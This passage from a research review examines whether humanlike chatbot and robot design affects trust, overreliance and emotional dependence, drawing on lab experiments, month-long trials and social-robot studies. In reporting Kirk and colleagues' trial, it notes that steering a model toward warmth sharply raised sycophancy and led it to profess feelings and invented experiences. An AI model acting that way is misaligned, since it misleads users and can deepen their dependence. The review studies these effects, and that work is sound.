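| Tool | 74.4% |

These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The companion video again led people to attribute more of a mind to language models, but this did not make them follow Theta's answers more often.

Participants agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers, but this figure may overstate how much they relied on it. A person who ignored Theta and guessed would agree with it half the time. Participants agreed with only 71% of its correct answers, and Chen and colleagues suspect that many already believed the wrong ones. Asking participants for their own answers first, as the weight-of-advice measure does, would have shown how many people Theta persuaded. The comparison between videos is still fair because all four groups answered the same questions.

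The machine video's one effect was to make people warier of answers in which Theta contradicted itself. Those who had watched it agreed with such answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. This didn't necessarily make them better at spotting false answers, since half of the self-contradictory ones were correct.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, and a chatbot whose manner was either warm or neutral. For each person, the chatbot was right about three of the questions and wrong about the other three. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

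When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Of the experiments described here, this one gives the most direct evidence that a humanlike manner can cause overreliance. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, with some always checking and others never doing so.

The study was small, though, and the stakes were low. Participants earned £0.10 for each question they answered, so they had little reason to spend long checking an answer. The chatbot's answer also appeared automatically, so the experiment tested whether people accept advice they are shown, not whether warmth leads them to ask for it.

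Yazan and colleagues measured whether people believed a factual claim, while the trust game measured whether they expected a fair partner. A warm manner could affect belief in a claim without affecting expectations of fairness, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the trust game, in which warmth and other humanlike cues made no difference.

Some humanlike language can reduce reliance. A chatbot that writes "I'm not sure, but..." sounds like a person, but it also warns the user that its answer may be wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that only 4% of people relied on an answer introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

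The word "I" may have had little to do with this. "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" also produced 4%, and "With high certainty it's" produced 92%, the same as "I'm completely sure it's". In these pairs, people responded to how confident the phrase was, with or without "I". But all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect of the pronoun.

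A better test compares personal and impersonal expressions of doubt on the same kind of wrong answer. Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024, using a search engine that gave AI answers to medical questions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists self-reported reliance and the accuracy of people's answers as its main outcomes. According to Yazan and colleagues, searching the web made participants less likely to agree blindly with the AI, but those with access to it were still less accurate overall than those without. Even a clear warning leaves the user with decisions to make. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that the reader of a long answer has to decide which uncertain parts matter and what to do about them.

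### Why voice, wording and warmth should not be pooled

Averaging all these results into one effect of "humanlike design" could be misleading, as an experiment in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) shows. In it, 193 university students in South Korea had one scripted counselling session with a chatbot called Cure, whose picture showed either a woman or a faceless robot.

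Cure also varied in how much it disclosed about itself. One version gave only facts. The light-disclosure version retold a painful experience that someone else had confided to it, and the deep-disclosure version presented the experience and the hurt as its own. Afterwards the students rated how close they felt to Cure on a seven-point scale.

| Picture | No disclosure | Light disclosure | Deep disclosure |
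|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

Going from light to deep disclosure lowered closeness by 0.76 points when Cure looked like a robot and raised it by 0.76 when Cure looked like a woman, so the average effect across the two pictures was zero. Jang and colleagues suggest that a claim to have suffered clashes with what people expect of a machine, but less so when the speaker looks human. Ratings of Cure's competence as a counsellor followed a similar but weaker pattern.

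Overall, students rated the version with a picture of a robot as more humanlike than the version with a photograph of a real person. Designers therefore can't assume that adding a humanlike feature will make people see an AI as more humanlike.

The exact numbers need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. The researchers did not preregister their analysis. They also removed 21 people from the group with the robot picture and light disclosure, which had the highest closeness score, because an unusual number of responses had arrived in a short time and differed from the rest of the sample.

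Another reason to treat humanlike cues separately is that they enter a conversation in different ways. A voice accompanies every word, whereas a user may see a name once and forget it. Warmth usually adds sentences, so a warm chatbot may also be more long-winded. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' design condition combined a name, an emoji, an informal tone and uneven timing, so the results don't show which of these put off the Japanese participants. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) describes a more precise design, in which eight versions of a chatbot separately vary the picture, the name ("David" or "bot#156") and the conversational style.

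Published results on trust are as mixed as these differences would suggest. Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 studies from January 2023 to June 2025, of which five concerned humanlike features. Four of the five were experiments:

- One found that a mismatch between an AI's voice and its appearance did not affect trusting behaviour.
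- Another found no difference in trust between humanlike and other explanations.
- In a third, describing the AI as more human affected whether people took its advice only when the analysis controlled for how competent it seemed.
- The fourth found that warmth built more trust than competence in humanlike chatbots, while the reverse was true of machine-like ones.

The fifth study, the only one that did not assign participants a humanlike cue, surveyed people who already used a voice assistant. Those who saw it as more humanlike trusted its integrity more, which was the most straightforward positive result among these studies. Cohn and colleagues found a similar link between people's impressions and their trust, although the cues they added did not raise trustworthiness ratings.

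Differences in measurement make the studies even harder to compare. Of the 33 studies in the review, 24 measured trust only by asking people about it, and 12 did not define it. In two healthcare studies by overlapping teams, which averaged 18 participants, people trusted text more than speech. Participants in the study by Cohn and colleagues instead rated spoken answers as more accurate, but believing a particular answer is different from trusting a system with one's health, and a pooled average would treat both as trust.

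### First contact and later growth

Random assignment makes these experiments good at measuring a cue's effect at first contact, but they can't measure how that effect grows. If a one-session experiment finds no difference, the cue may have no effect, or it may make dependence grow faster or level off at a higher point, which would take longer to detect.

A difference at first contact may also fade. In Chen and colleagues' second study, some people rated the mental capacities of language models straight after the video, and others rated them after answering the eight questions with Theta. Among people who watched the companion video, the average rating for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, was 5.83 in the first group and 5.41 in the second. A few minutes of working with the AI's imperfect answers seem to have undone part of the video's effect, though this comparison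 was exploratory and only just statistically significant.

Researchers could learn more from a single session. Cohn's participants each rated 20 answers in random order, which is enough to check whether the voice mattered more for the first answer than for the last. The published analysis does not include the order of the questions, and adding it would only show how the voice's effect changed over minutes.

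People in these experiments also had no real choice about using the AI, because the researchers recruited them and the chatbot or its answers came with the task. Outside the laboratory, dependence grows because people keep returning to AI when they could do something else. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues came closest to measuring this by asking people whether they would use AI again. Brazilians who had talked to a humanlike version were more likely to say yes, but the study ended before anyone could check whether they did.

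## Trials and panels that follow users for weeks

Several research teams have had people use a chatbot regularly for three or four weeks and recorded how their feelings changed. These studies are the closest experiments have come to measuring how fast dependence forms, since a single session gives people no time to start missing the chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* is the largest of them and the one that varied humanlike behaviour most precisely. A team from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published it in December 2025, with Hannah Rose Kirk as first author.

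### A dial for warmth

The easiest way to make a chatbot warmer is to instruct it to be friendly. But a user can undo the instruction by asking for a different manner, and friendliness of this kind has no units. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. At one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, the researchers added another list of numbers, called a steering vector:

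new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

They trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They trained it until adding the vector made relationship-seeking replies more likely and relationship-avoiding replies less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite.

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the vector's direction and strength. At +1, the AI joked, professed feelings, claimed to have lived through things, told the user more and more about itself, and showed an interest in the relationship. At −1, it was cold and formal. At 0, it behaved as it normally would. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the AI seemed rose roughly linearly with λ, while its replies stayed nearly as coherent.

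The setting was also hard to override. When simulated users asked the AI to change its style halfway through a conversation, strongly steered versions moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Models given only written instructions moved by about four points.

Raising λ increased not only warmth but also sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The main trial used a narrower range, but its warmer versions were probably more sycophantic too. Its results therefore can't separate the effects of humanlike cues, relationship-building and agreement.

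For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 adults whose age, sex and ethnicity matched the UK census. Participants talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to emotional or political topics, and to an AI that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the groups. Another 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

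A third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so every day. Random assignment should have spread these people evenly across the settings, but their earlier use means the trial did not follow everyone from the start of their experience with AI.

### Liking less, wanting more

Kirk and colleagues borrow from addiction research a distinction between "liking" something, the pleasure it gives, and "wanting" it, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette he barely enjoys.

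The trial measured liking by having participants rate how likeable and engaging the AI was after every conversation. It measured wanting mainly by having them rate, on Fridays, their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The paper calls this separation distress, and it is the closest measure the trial had to emotional dependence. These ratings all ran from 0 to 100.

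The table compares the two warm settings (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1). A positive number means a higher rating for the warm AI.

| Outcome | Average gap | Gap at first measurement | Gap at last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.40 | 11 | 4 |
| Separation distress | 6.04 | about 4.7 (estimate) | about 7.4 (estimate) |
| Feeling understood | 10.34 | about 11.5 (estimate) | about 9.2 (estimate) |
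| A friend more than a tool | 14.48 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Helpful | 0.22 | no significant change | no significant change |

The warm AI lost most of its advantage in engagingness over 20 sessions. Its ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, while other people's ratings of the cold AI rose by 0.19. A novelty effect would explain why the warm AI's ratings fell, but not why the cold AI's rose.

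Separation distress, by contrast, increased by an average of 1.92 points a week across the settings, and by a further 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ. The average λ was 0.75 for the warm settings and −0.75 for the cold ones, so the gap in distress between them should have widened by about 0.9 points a week. If it widened steadily around its average of 6.04 points, it was about 4.7 points on the first Friday and 7.4 on the fourth. On this estimate, a little under two thirds of the final gap existed after five conversations. The estimates for feeling understood use the same calculation.

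The evidence for an average gap in distress is much stronger than the evidence that the gap grew. If the trends did not really differ, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 4.5% of the time (p = 0.045), just under the usual 5% threshold. For the average gap, that figure is below 0.1%.

The warm AI led participants to see it more as a friend and less as a tool, by more than 14 points, one of the largest effects in the trial. This shift appeared within the first week, and ratings showed no significant trend over time. Most people still placed the AI nearer to a tool.

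The researchers point out that fading excitement and growing attachment are normal in a good human relationship. They worry because participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, and this decline was faster with the warmer AI. Four weeks of using the warm AI had no detectable effect on emotional health or on social health, a measure that covered loneliness and social contact. People's mood improved more during a conversation with the warm AI than with the cold one, but this benefit shrank with repetition.

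Warmth had a smaller effect on reliance, which was 2.71 points higher with the warm AI. The score averages two questions, one about using the AI's information or advice during the week and one about wishing to consult it between sessions. The paper discusses changes over time in distress and feeling understood, but not whether the effect of warmth on reliance grew. The reported result is therefore a difference in the level of reliance, and doesn't show whether warmth changed how fast reliance developed. The trial also didn't test whether participants accepted wrong answers, so it can't show overreliance.

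### Faster growth or a higher ceiling

A widening gap is consistent with the speed-only claim. If warmth only raises the rate at which people come to depend on AI, the gap should widen before it closes, and four weeks may be too short to see it close.

The table gives two sets of values for the growth model. Both roughly reproduce the estimated gaps and the reported average rise in distress. The warm and cold groups start at the same level in each set.

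| What warmth changes | Distance from start to ceiling | Rate per week | Gap, week 1 | Gap, week 4 | Gap, week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate only | 15 points for both | 0.13 cold, 0.57 warm | 4.7 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling only | 12 cold, 19.6 warm | 0.95 for both | 4.7 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

These two explanations predict gaps that differ by only about a third of a point in weeks two and three, too little for even a trial of this size to detect, but by seven points after six months. These values are illustrative, not estimates of anyone's real rate or ceiling, but they show that the trial's results could occur whether warmth only makes distress appear sooner or permanently deepens it.

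Warmth might also have raised the starting level. Participants first answered the question about distress at the end of the first week, so an immediate effect of the first conversation would look the same as five days of rapid growth.

Neither curve fits the raw averages well, because both flatten as they approach the ceiling, while most of the rise in distress came in the final week. Kirk and colleagues link this late rise to participants being about to lose daily access. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but on the fourth it meant the end of the study. Someone whose attachment had stopped growing in week two could still have felt sadder on the last day.

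That explains why distress rose in every group, but not why it rose more steeply with the warmer AI. Perhaps the prospect of a permanent goodbye revealed a difference in attachment that a weekend apart did not. If so, the difference may have existed for some time before the survey detected it, and the slope is weak evidence of how fast it formed.

In a four-week panel study, Hwang and colleagues followed people who already had AI companions as they used an unfamiliar, plain chatbot. By the third week, participants' views of the plain chatbot had converged on their views of their own companions.

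This is roughly what the speed-only claim predicts, that a plain design reaches the same level as a more personal one, given time. But the participants had already shown that they could become close to an AI, and may have brought their habits with them. Nobody randomly assigned them a companion or the plain chatbot as their first AI. How people see a chatbot is also different from how much they need it. In Kirk's trial, people's view of the AI as friend or tool settled within a week while distress kept rising, so the two can change at different rates, and convergence in how people see the designs would not guarantee convergence in how much they need them.

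### Who becomes attached, and at what dose

Kirk and colleagues also fitted separate trends in liking and wanting for each participant, because the average gap in distress doesn't show how many people became attached.

- Both rose for 44.8% of people.
- Both fell for 19.1%.
- Liking rose without more wanting for 12.7%.
- Wanting rose while liking fell for 23.4%, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence.

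About one more person ended up in the last group for every 20 people who used warm AI instead of cold AI, which implies that about 26% of warm-AI users and 21% of cold-AI users fell into it. The difference was one more person in every 12 when people who discussed emotional topics with a warm AI were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

These figures are the trial's closest estimate of the share of users who become dependent, but membership in the group is only a rough measure of dependence. A person could be included if their sadness rose and their enthusiasm fell, even if both changes were small. Sadness rose across the whole trial because the trial was ending, and enthusiasm for the warm AI had further to fall because it started higher. Some of the extra people in the group may therefore have only enjoyed the AI while it was new, lost some of that enthusiasm, and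 felt slightly sad on the last day.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's connections with robots and chatbots. The connections mattered to the people who had them, but the review concluded that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

In Kirk's trial, participants' own characteristics mattered more than the AI's manner. Heavy users of AI reported 11.4 points more separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, nearly twice the average effect of warmth. People with poorer social health found the AI less engaging but said they were more likely to seek AI company in future. The researchers ran 104 tests of whether combining warmth with emotional topics affected some kinds of people more than others, and found no reliable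 difference. Heavy users seem to become more attached to any AI, and the trial gives no evidence that a warm manner affects them more than it affects other people.

Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting and were lower at the warmest one. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to see how ordinary products compared. Relationship-seeking had increased over those years, and the typical 2025 model matched a setting of 0.28, between the default Llama and the moderately warm version. Making such a model somewhat warmer might therefore increase attachment, but making it extremely warm might put users off.

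The trial also included a behavioural test. After the last survey, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could choose to say goodbye to their AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time but didn't change their pay. Of those who had used the AI for a month, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had used it once.

But the warm AI did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold AI overall. The moderately warm version got the most, but the coldest version also got many, possibly because users were curious how such a formal system would respond. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. Users' behaviour was thus clearly linked to repeated use, but much less consistently to warmth.

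Participants also rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship or emotional support in future. After a month, people who had used the warm AI scored 5.83 points higher than those who had used the cold AI, adjusted for their initial ratings. Among people who had only one session, warmth made no detectable difference.

People with one session answered about a month after their only conversation, while those with twenty answered on the day of their last one, so the comparison does not establish that warmth needs repeated use to have a lasting effect. The effect in the longer trial might also fade after a month without contact. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty, although both groups came from the same pool.

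### A month with a voice

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a trial of similar length with a commercial product, OpenAI's ChatGPT running GPT-4o. They asked 981 people to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. One group typed to the ordinary chatbot, another spoke to a version with a neutral, professional voice, and a third spoke to a version with an engaging voice that was more expressive in tone and content. The researchers also assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice.

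The March 2025 version of the paper reported that using a voice chatbot was associated with less emotional dependence than typing. With daily time on the chatbot held constant, people with the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower than those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 5, and people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower. These differences were smaller among heavy users. The abstract of the revised version instead reports no significant effect of the assigned condition. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition.

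Holding usage time constant can mislead when the design itself changes how long people talk, because random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Users averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Suppose a mildly interested user would type for four minutes or speak for six. If she is given the voice, an analysis that matches people by minutes compares her with someone who types for six minutes, who is probably keener on the chatbot to begin with. That keenness may make the typist more dependent, which would make the voice look protective.

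An effect of about a tenth of a point was small in any case. The later finding is better evidence of the voices' effect because it compares the groups the researchers created. Neither version provides evidence that a more humanlike voice increased dependence.

The trial might also have missed an early effect because participants first answered the questions about emotional dependence after a week with the chatbot, and the March analysis adjusted the final scores for those first answers. If an engaging voice had made people dependent within days, the adjustment would have removed most of that effect. In Kirk's trial, about two thirds of the estimated gap in distress had appeared by the end of the first week, so an analysis that started from that point would have found only the remaining third.

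The scale may also have been too coarse. After the first week, average emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so many people must have scored at or near the bottom, where small differences don't show.

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is a correlation. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent at the end of the trial, even after the analysis adjusted for their earlier scores. The extra time could have caused these changes, or people who were becoming dependent or having a bad month could have chosen to talk for longer. The trial randomly assigned voices and topics but let people decide how far to exceed the five-minute minimum. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, although one averaged nearly 28.

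### The topic of conversation

In these trials, what people discussed sometimes mattered more than which chatbot they used. In Kirk's trial, people who discussed their own feelings and problems scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than people who debated UK policy, about three times the effect of a warm manner. The gap was 7.21 points in the first week and 10.06 in the fourth, so over 70% of the fourth-week gap had appeared by the first survey. For willingness to share personal thoughts, the gap grew from 4.15 to 9.26 points, so less than half of it was there at the start.

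Part of the difference in reliance may come from the questions people asked. A person who asks how to deal with a difficult sister gets advice she can follow that week, while one who debates environmental regulation has little to act on. But the questions differed from the first day, so they wouldn't by themselves make the gap in reliance grow.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, analyzed a different outcome for the 981 people in the ChatGPT trial. Participants had said at the start and end whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI about personal issues.

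| Assigned topic | Preference for AI | Preference for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | up 11.6% | down 10.3% |
| Their own choice | up 9.5% | down 5.4% |
| Non-personal | little change | little change |

Shi and colleagues argue that many users never set out to seek comfort from AI. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions how upset she is, gets a kind reply, and is more likely to bring up her feelings next time. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices more likely.

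If they are right, rate and ceiling are harder to separate. In the growth model, a person's ceiling is fixed. But if early comfort from an AI leads someone to confide less in her friends, and those friendships weaken, her need for the AI may end up greater than it otherwise would have been. A cue that only sped up the first few weeks could then raise the ceiling indirectly. In a related correlation from Kirk's trial, people who were sadder about losing their AI were also more interested in future AI companionship. Neither result shows that the first feeling caused the second, since a person who is open to AI company would probably score high on both.

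The reanalysis provides little evidence about humanlike design because it compares topics and does not report results for each voice separately. Shi and colleagues describe the shift as the result of routine conversation with no special emotional design, but a third of the participants in the original trial used the engaging voice, which the researchers had designed to be more emotionally expressive. Separate results for the text group would show whether the ordinary chatbot produced the same shift.

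The two analyses also show that the effect of personal topics depends on which outcome is measured. In the March 2025 version, people with personal topics ended up slightly less emotionally dependent than those who chose their own topics, once usage time was held constant. In the reanalysis, the personal-topic group moved furthest towards preferring AI for personal problems. A person can come to see a chatbot as a good place to take a problem without being distressed when it is unavailable.

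### Why the trials disagree

In Kirk's trial, warmth increased distress and reliance, while the revised analysis of Fang's trial showed no significant effect of condition. One likely reason is that Kirk's conditions differed more. The main comparison was between an AI that the researchers made warmer than normal and one they made colder than normal. Nobody sells anything quite like the coldest version, so the six-point gap probably overstates the effect of making an ordinary product warmer. Fang's text group used ordinary ChatGPT, which already wrote in a fairly humanlike way, so adding a voice was a smaller change. If attachment peaks at moderate warmth, that change might add little attachment or even reduce it.

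The cues also differed. A voice changes how every sentence sounds, whereas Kirk's steering vector changed what the AI claimed about itself and how much it seemed to care about the relationship. Those changes may matter more for attachment than a voice does, but no trial has compared the two directly over several weeks.

The studies also measure different outcomes, which widens the gap between their results. People agree more readily that they feel sad on a Friday than that they need a chatbot, so Kirk's question could detect mild feelings that would score near the minimum on Fang's scale.

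Kirk's and Fang's trials mostly compared one AI with another, and those comparisons would not reveal an effect that every version has. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compared using AI with going without it. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day.

Two weeks without AI slightly reduced loneliness, and the reduction was still present two weeks after people started using AI again. They also spent more time socialising and met more people face to face. Some said they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to the AI. Since 84.4% of the participants used AI mostly to get things done, it had probably added to their loneliness by replacing contact with people rather than through attachment to a humanlike companion. Zhao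 and colleagues did not vary how humanlike the AI was, but their result suggests why Kirk's trial could find no difference in social health between warm and cold versions even if both harmed it.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika or to play word games for 21 days. After the study, 14 people kept using the chatbot and 40 kept playing the games, or roughly 15% and 44% if the groups were about the same size.

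On this measure, an app with a name, an avatar and a friendly manner was less habit-forming than puzzles with no personality. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the humanlike cues, because a game differs from a chatbot in almost every respect. A plain chatbot might have kept even fewer users than Replika. Continued use could also reflect enjoyment rather than dependence. But the result does show that most people were able and willing to stop after three weeks of daily contact with a companion app.

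That result also shows a limitation of the other trials, which asked or paid people to return. Requiring use helps researchers measure how feelings change with exposure, because it keeps exposure similar across groups. But humanlike design might create dependence mainly by making people come back more often, and a fixed schedule could hide that effect. It also keeps bored participants talking to a chatbot that they would have deleted in the first week, as many of Guingrich and Graziano's participants did once they were free to, so it could exaggerate how attached a typical user would become.

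## Studies of people and social robots

A social robot talks, gestures or otherwise follows social rules when it interacts with people. Researchers have brought people back to meet the same robot several times, placed robots in classrooms and homes for months, and in one case returned to the families four years later. The chatbot trials lasted about a month, so the robot studies are better suited to studying how first impressions change over time.

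### Pooled results on trust and use

Many robot experiments are small, so it makes sense to start with meta-analyses, which combine the results of other studies. Eileen Roesler and colleagues (2021) pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*. Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *Talking body*, summarise the result as a medium-sized positive effect of humanlike design, both overall and on trust. By the usual convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation. If trust scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of people who meet the humanlike robot would trust it more than the average person who meets the machine-like one trusts that robot.

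That is far more than Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found in their trust game with chatbots, where the difference was practically zero. But most of the studies Roesler's team pooled measured how people perceived a robot. The team found no positive effect on task performance, which reflects behaviour rather than opinion.

The other large meta-analysis, *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021), covers customer service. It pooled 108 samples with about 11,000 people and included chatbots and other AI as well as physical robots. Customers who saw a robot as more humanlike trusted it more and were more willing to use it, though the strength of the link depended on the robot's apparent gender and the type of service. The meta-analysis looked at intention to use a robot rather than actual use. People who already like a robot may also describe it as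 more human, which could explain part of the link.

*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) gives another reason to read the pooled trust effect narrowly. It reviews 53 studies of trust and the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel at something almost but not quite human. Most of these studies showed people still images or asked them to imagine a situation, then asked how much they trusted the robot or character. In one study that also looked at behaviour (Kulms and Kopp, 2019), participants reported more trust in a more humanlike agent, but whether they took its advice depended on how good the advice was.

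Also, not every experiment finds the effect on reported trust. Haresamudram's team showed people videos of a humanoid robot or a loudspeaker, with one of four voices ranging from less to more human. Body and voice both changed how human the agent seemed, but neither significantly affected trust. The pooled results are reasonable evidence that people give humanlike robots better trust ratings at first contact, but weak evidence that they rely on them more.

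### How first impressions age

*The persistence of first impressions* (2021) addresses timing most directly. In this study, 49 people played a geography game with a robot in three sessions, three to ten days apart. *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, with 52 participants in the analysis.

The robot, Furhat, is a head with a translucent mask and a projector inside that casts a face onto it. This let the researchers change the face and nothing else. Some people saw a face based on a photograph of a person, some a mechanical face with visible screws, and some a blend of the two. In every session they chatted with the robot for two minutes, spent ten minutes describing countries on a map for it to guess, and then chatted again. An operator chose the robot's lines from a prepared list. The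 table gives average ratings across the three sessions.

| Rating | Human face | Blended face | Mechanical face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.99 | 3.44 | 3.87 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 4.37 | 4.68 |
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 2.87 | 3.16 |
| Discomfort (1 to 7) | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.82 |

The humanlike robot was rated higher on warmth and competence at both the start and the end, but its ratings did not rise any faster. On the growth curve, that would mean a higher line with the same shape. This is the opposite of the speed-only claim, under which the difference should close with time.

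The evidence is thin, though. The study had about 17 people per face, a sample planned to detect only strong effects, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference in growth. The face had no significant effect in a test that combined all six ratings, and differences appeared only when the researchers tested each rating separately. None of the ratings measures dependence. People did not feel reliably more involved with the humanlike robot or score reliably better or worse in the game.

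Ratings of competence settled first, while the sense of threat fluctuated most. Discomfort fell from 2.02 after the first session to 1.64 after the third. If impressions of chatbots settle in the same order, people may decide early whether a system is good enough to consult but take longer to feel at ease with it.

The review *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) reaches a seemingly different conclusion, that the impression made by a robot's body matters less as people see what the robot can do. Its example is a robot that looks built to handle objects but fails with heavy ones. Both findings could be right if a first impression lasts until something contradicts it. Furhat behaved the same way with all three faces, and nothing in a map game would show that a warm-looking robot was not warm.

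### The novelty effect in classrooms and homes

Longer studies show interest fading, but most followed only one robot. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) describes a nine-week trial in which Takayuki Kanda and colleagues put a humanoid robot in an elementary school. The children were very excited at first and played with it often, but sought it out less over the following weeks. By the eighth week, they treated it as an ordinary member of the class and made an information board about its character. The trial had no comparison class with a less humanlike robot, so it can't show whether humanlike design made the children's interest start higher, fade faster or settle at a higher level.

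The average may also hide differences in how people's responses change over time. In a panel study by Kühne and colleagues, also summarised by Zhao and McEwen, children aged eight and nine saw the most human qualities in a robot at their first meeting and generally fewer after that, but some kept a moderate or high impression throughout. Average involvement could therefore fall even if a minority stayed as involved as they were on the first day, and those people are the most important to identify when studying dependence.

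Families can stay attached to a robot after they stop using it for its original purpose. In 2021, the families in Zhao and McEwen's study hosted a robot that read with their preschool children. Four years later the children were seven to ten years old and had outgrown its lessons, but 18 of the 19 families the researchers reached still had it. Many kept it charged, used it to play music, or left it on in the room, and parents and children spoke of it with affection. This resembles Kirk's trial, where the warm AI became less engaging while people grew sadder to lose it. But it is much weaker evidence of need than the trial, because keeping an object takes little effort and families also keep toys such as teddy bears.

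People may form this kind of bond without humanlike cues. In a six-month study of 30 households with a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, owners named the machine, saw a personality in its movements, and tidied the floor to help it.

Perugia's experiment suggests that novelty can also return after a break. Eye-tracking glasses showed that participants looked at the robot for 73% of the opening chat in the first session and 58% of the closing one. About a week later, the figures were 72% and 64%. They held steady only in the third session, at 69% and 68%. The researchers caution that growing comfort with the robot may also have affected these figures. Still, weekly meetings might keep a robot interesting for longer than daily use would, and people rarely go a week without the phone they use to talk to a chatbot.

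### Confiding in a robot for five weeks

In some studies, people became more involved over time. For *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025) recruited people in Britain who looked after a relative or friend without pay. Thirty-four of them talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and a rigid face, twice a week for five weeks. Pepper asked three questions per session about everyday subjects such as work, money or friendships.

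The carers told Pepper more as the sessions went on, with the fitted trend rising from about 20 seconds and 52 words per answer in the first session to about 45 seconds and 111 words in the tenth. The researchers had put the topics in random order, so a drift towards more personal questions can't explain the increase. The carers also came to see Pepper as warmer and more comforting. Their reported loneliness fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale over the ten sessions, but the strain they felt from caring did not change.

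An earlier study by the same group also ran for ten sessions over five weeks and found the same growth in disclosure, though its participants were not selected for being carers. Both conditions used the same robot but framed the questions differently.

Neither study can show whether humanlike design made people open up sooner or more, because everyone talked to the same Pepper robot, and a talking box might have worked as well. The carers' study also had no group without a robot, so loneliness might have fallen anyway, and people who are paid to answer questions may learn to give fuller answers. The analysis fitted a straight line, so it can't show whether disclosure was close to levelling off. The studies do show that people can stay involved after the novelty wears off. In the chatbot study by Croes and Antheunis, by contrast, people disclosed less over the course of seven conversations.

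van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, did vary the robot's behaviour. They expected older people to grow attached to Pepper over time, and more so if it displayed emotion. Fourteen residents of two retirement villages had eight short sessions over four weeks, in which Pepper taught them about the wonders of the ancient and modern world. The emotive version raised its voice and chin and spoke faster when the material was happy, and did the reverse when it was sad. Ten people had four sessions with each version, and four had only the neutral one.

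Neither expectation held. Attachment was mostly low to medium and did not grow measurably. It showed no sign of starting higher, rising faster or ending higher with the humanlike version, but with 14 people the study could have detected only a very large effect. The emotional display was also deliberately mild, and a lecture on the Statue of Zeus gives people little reason to bond with the lecturer.

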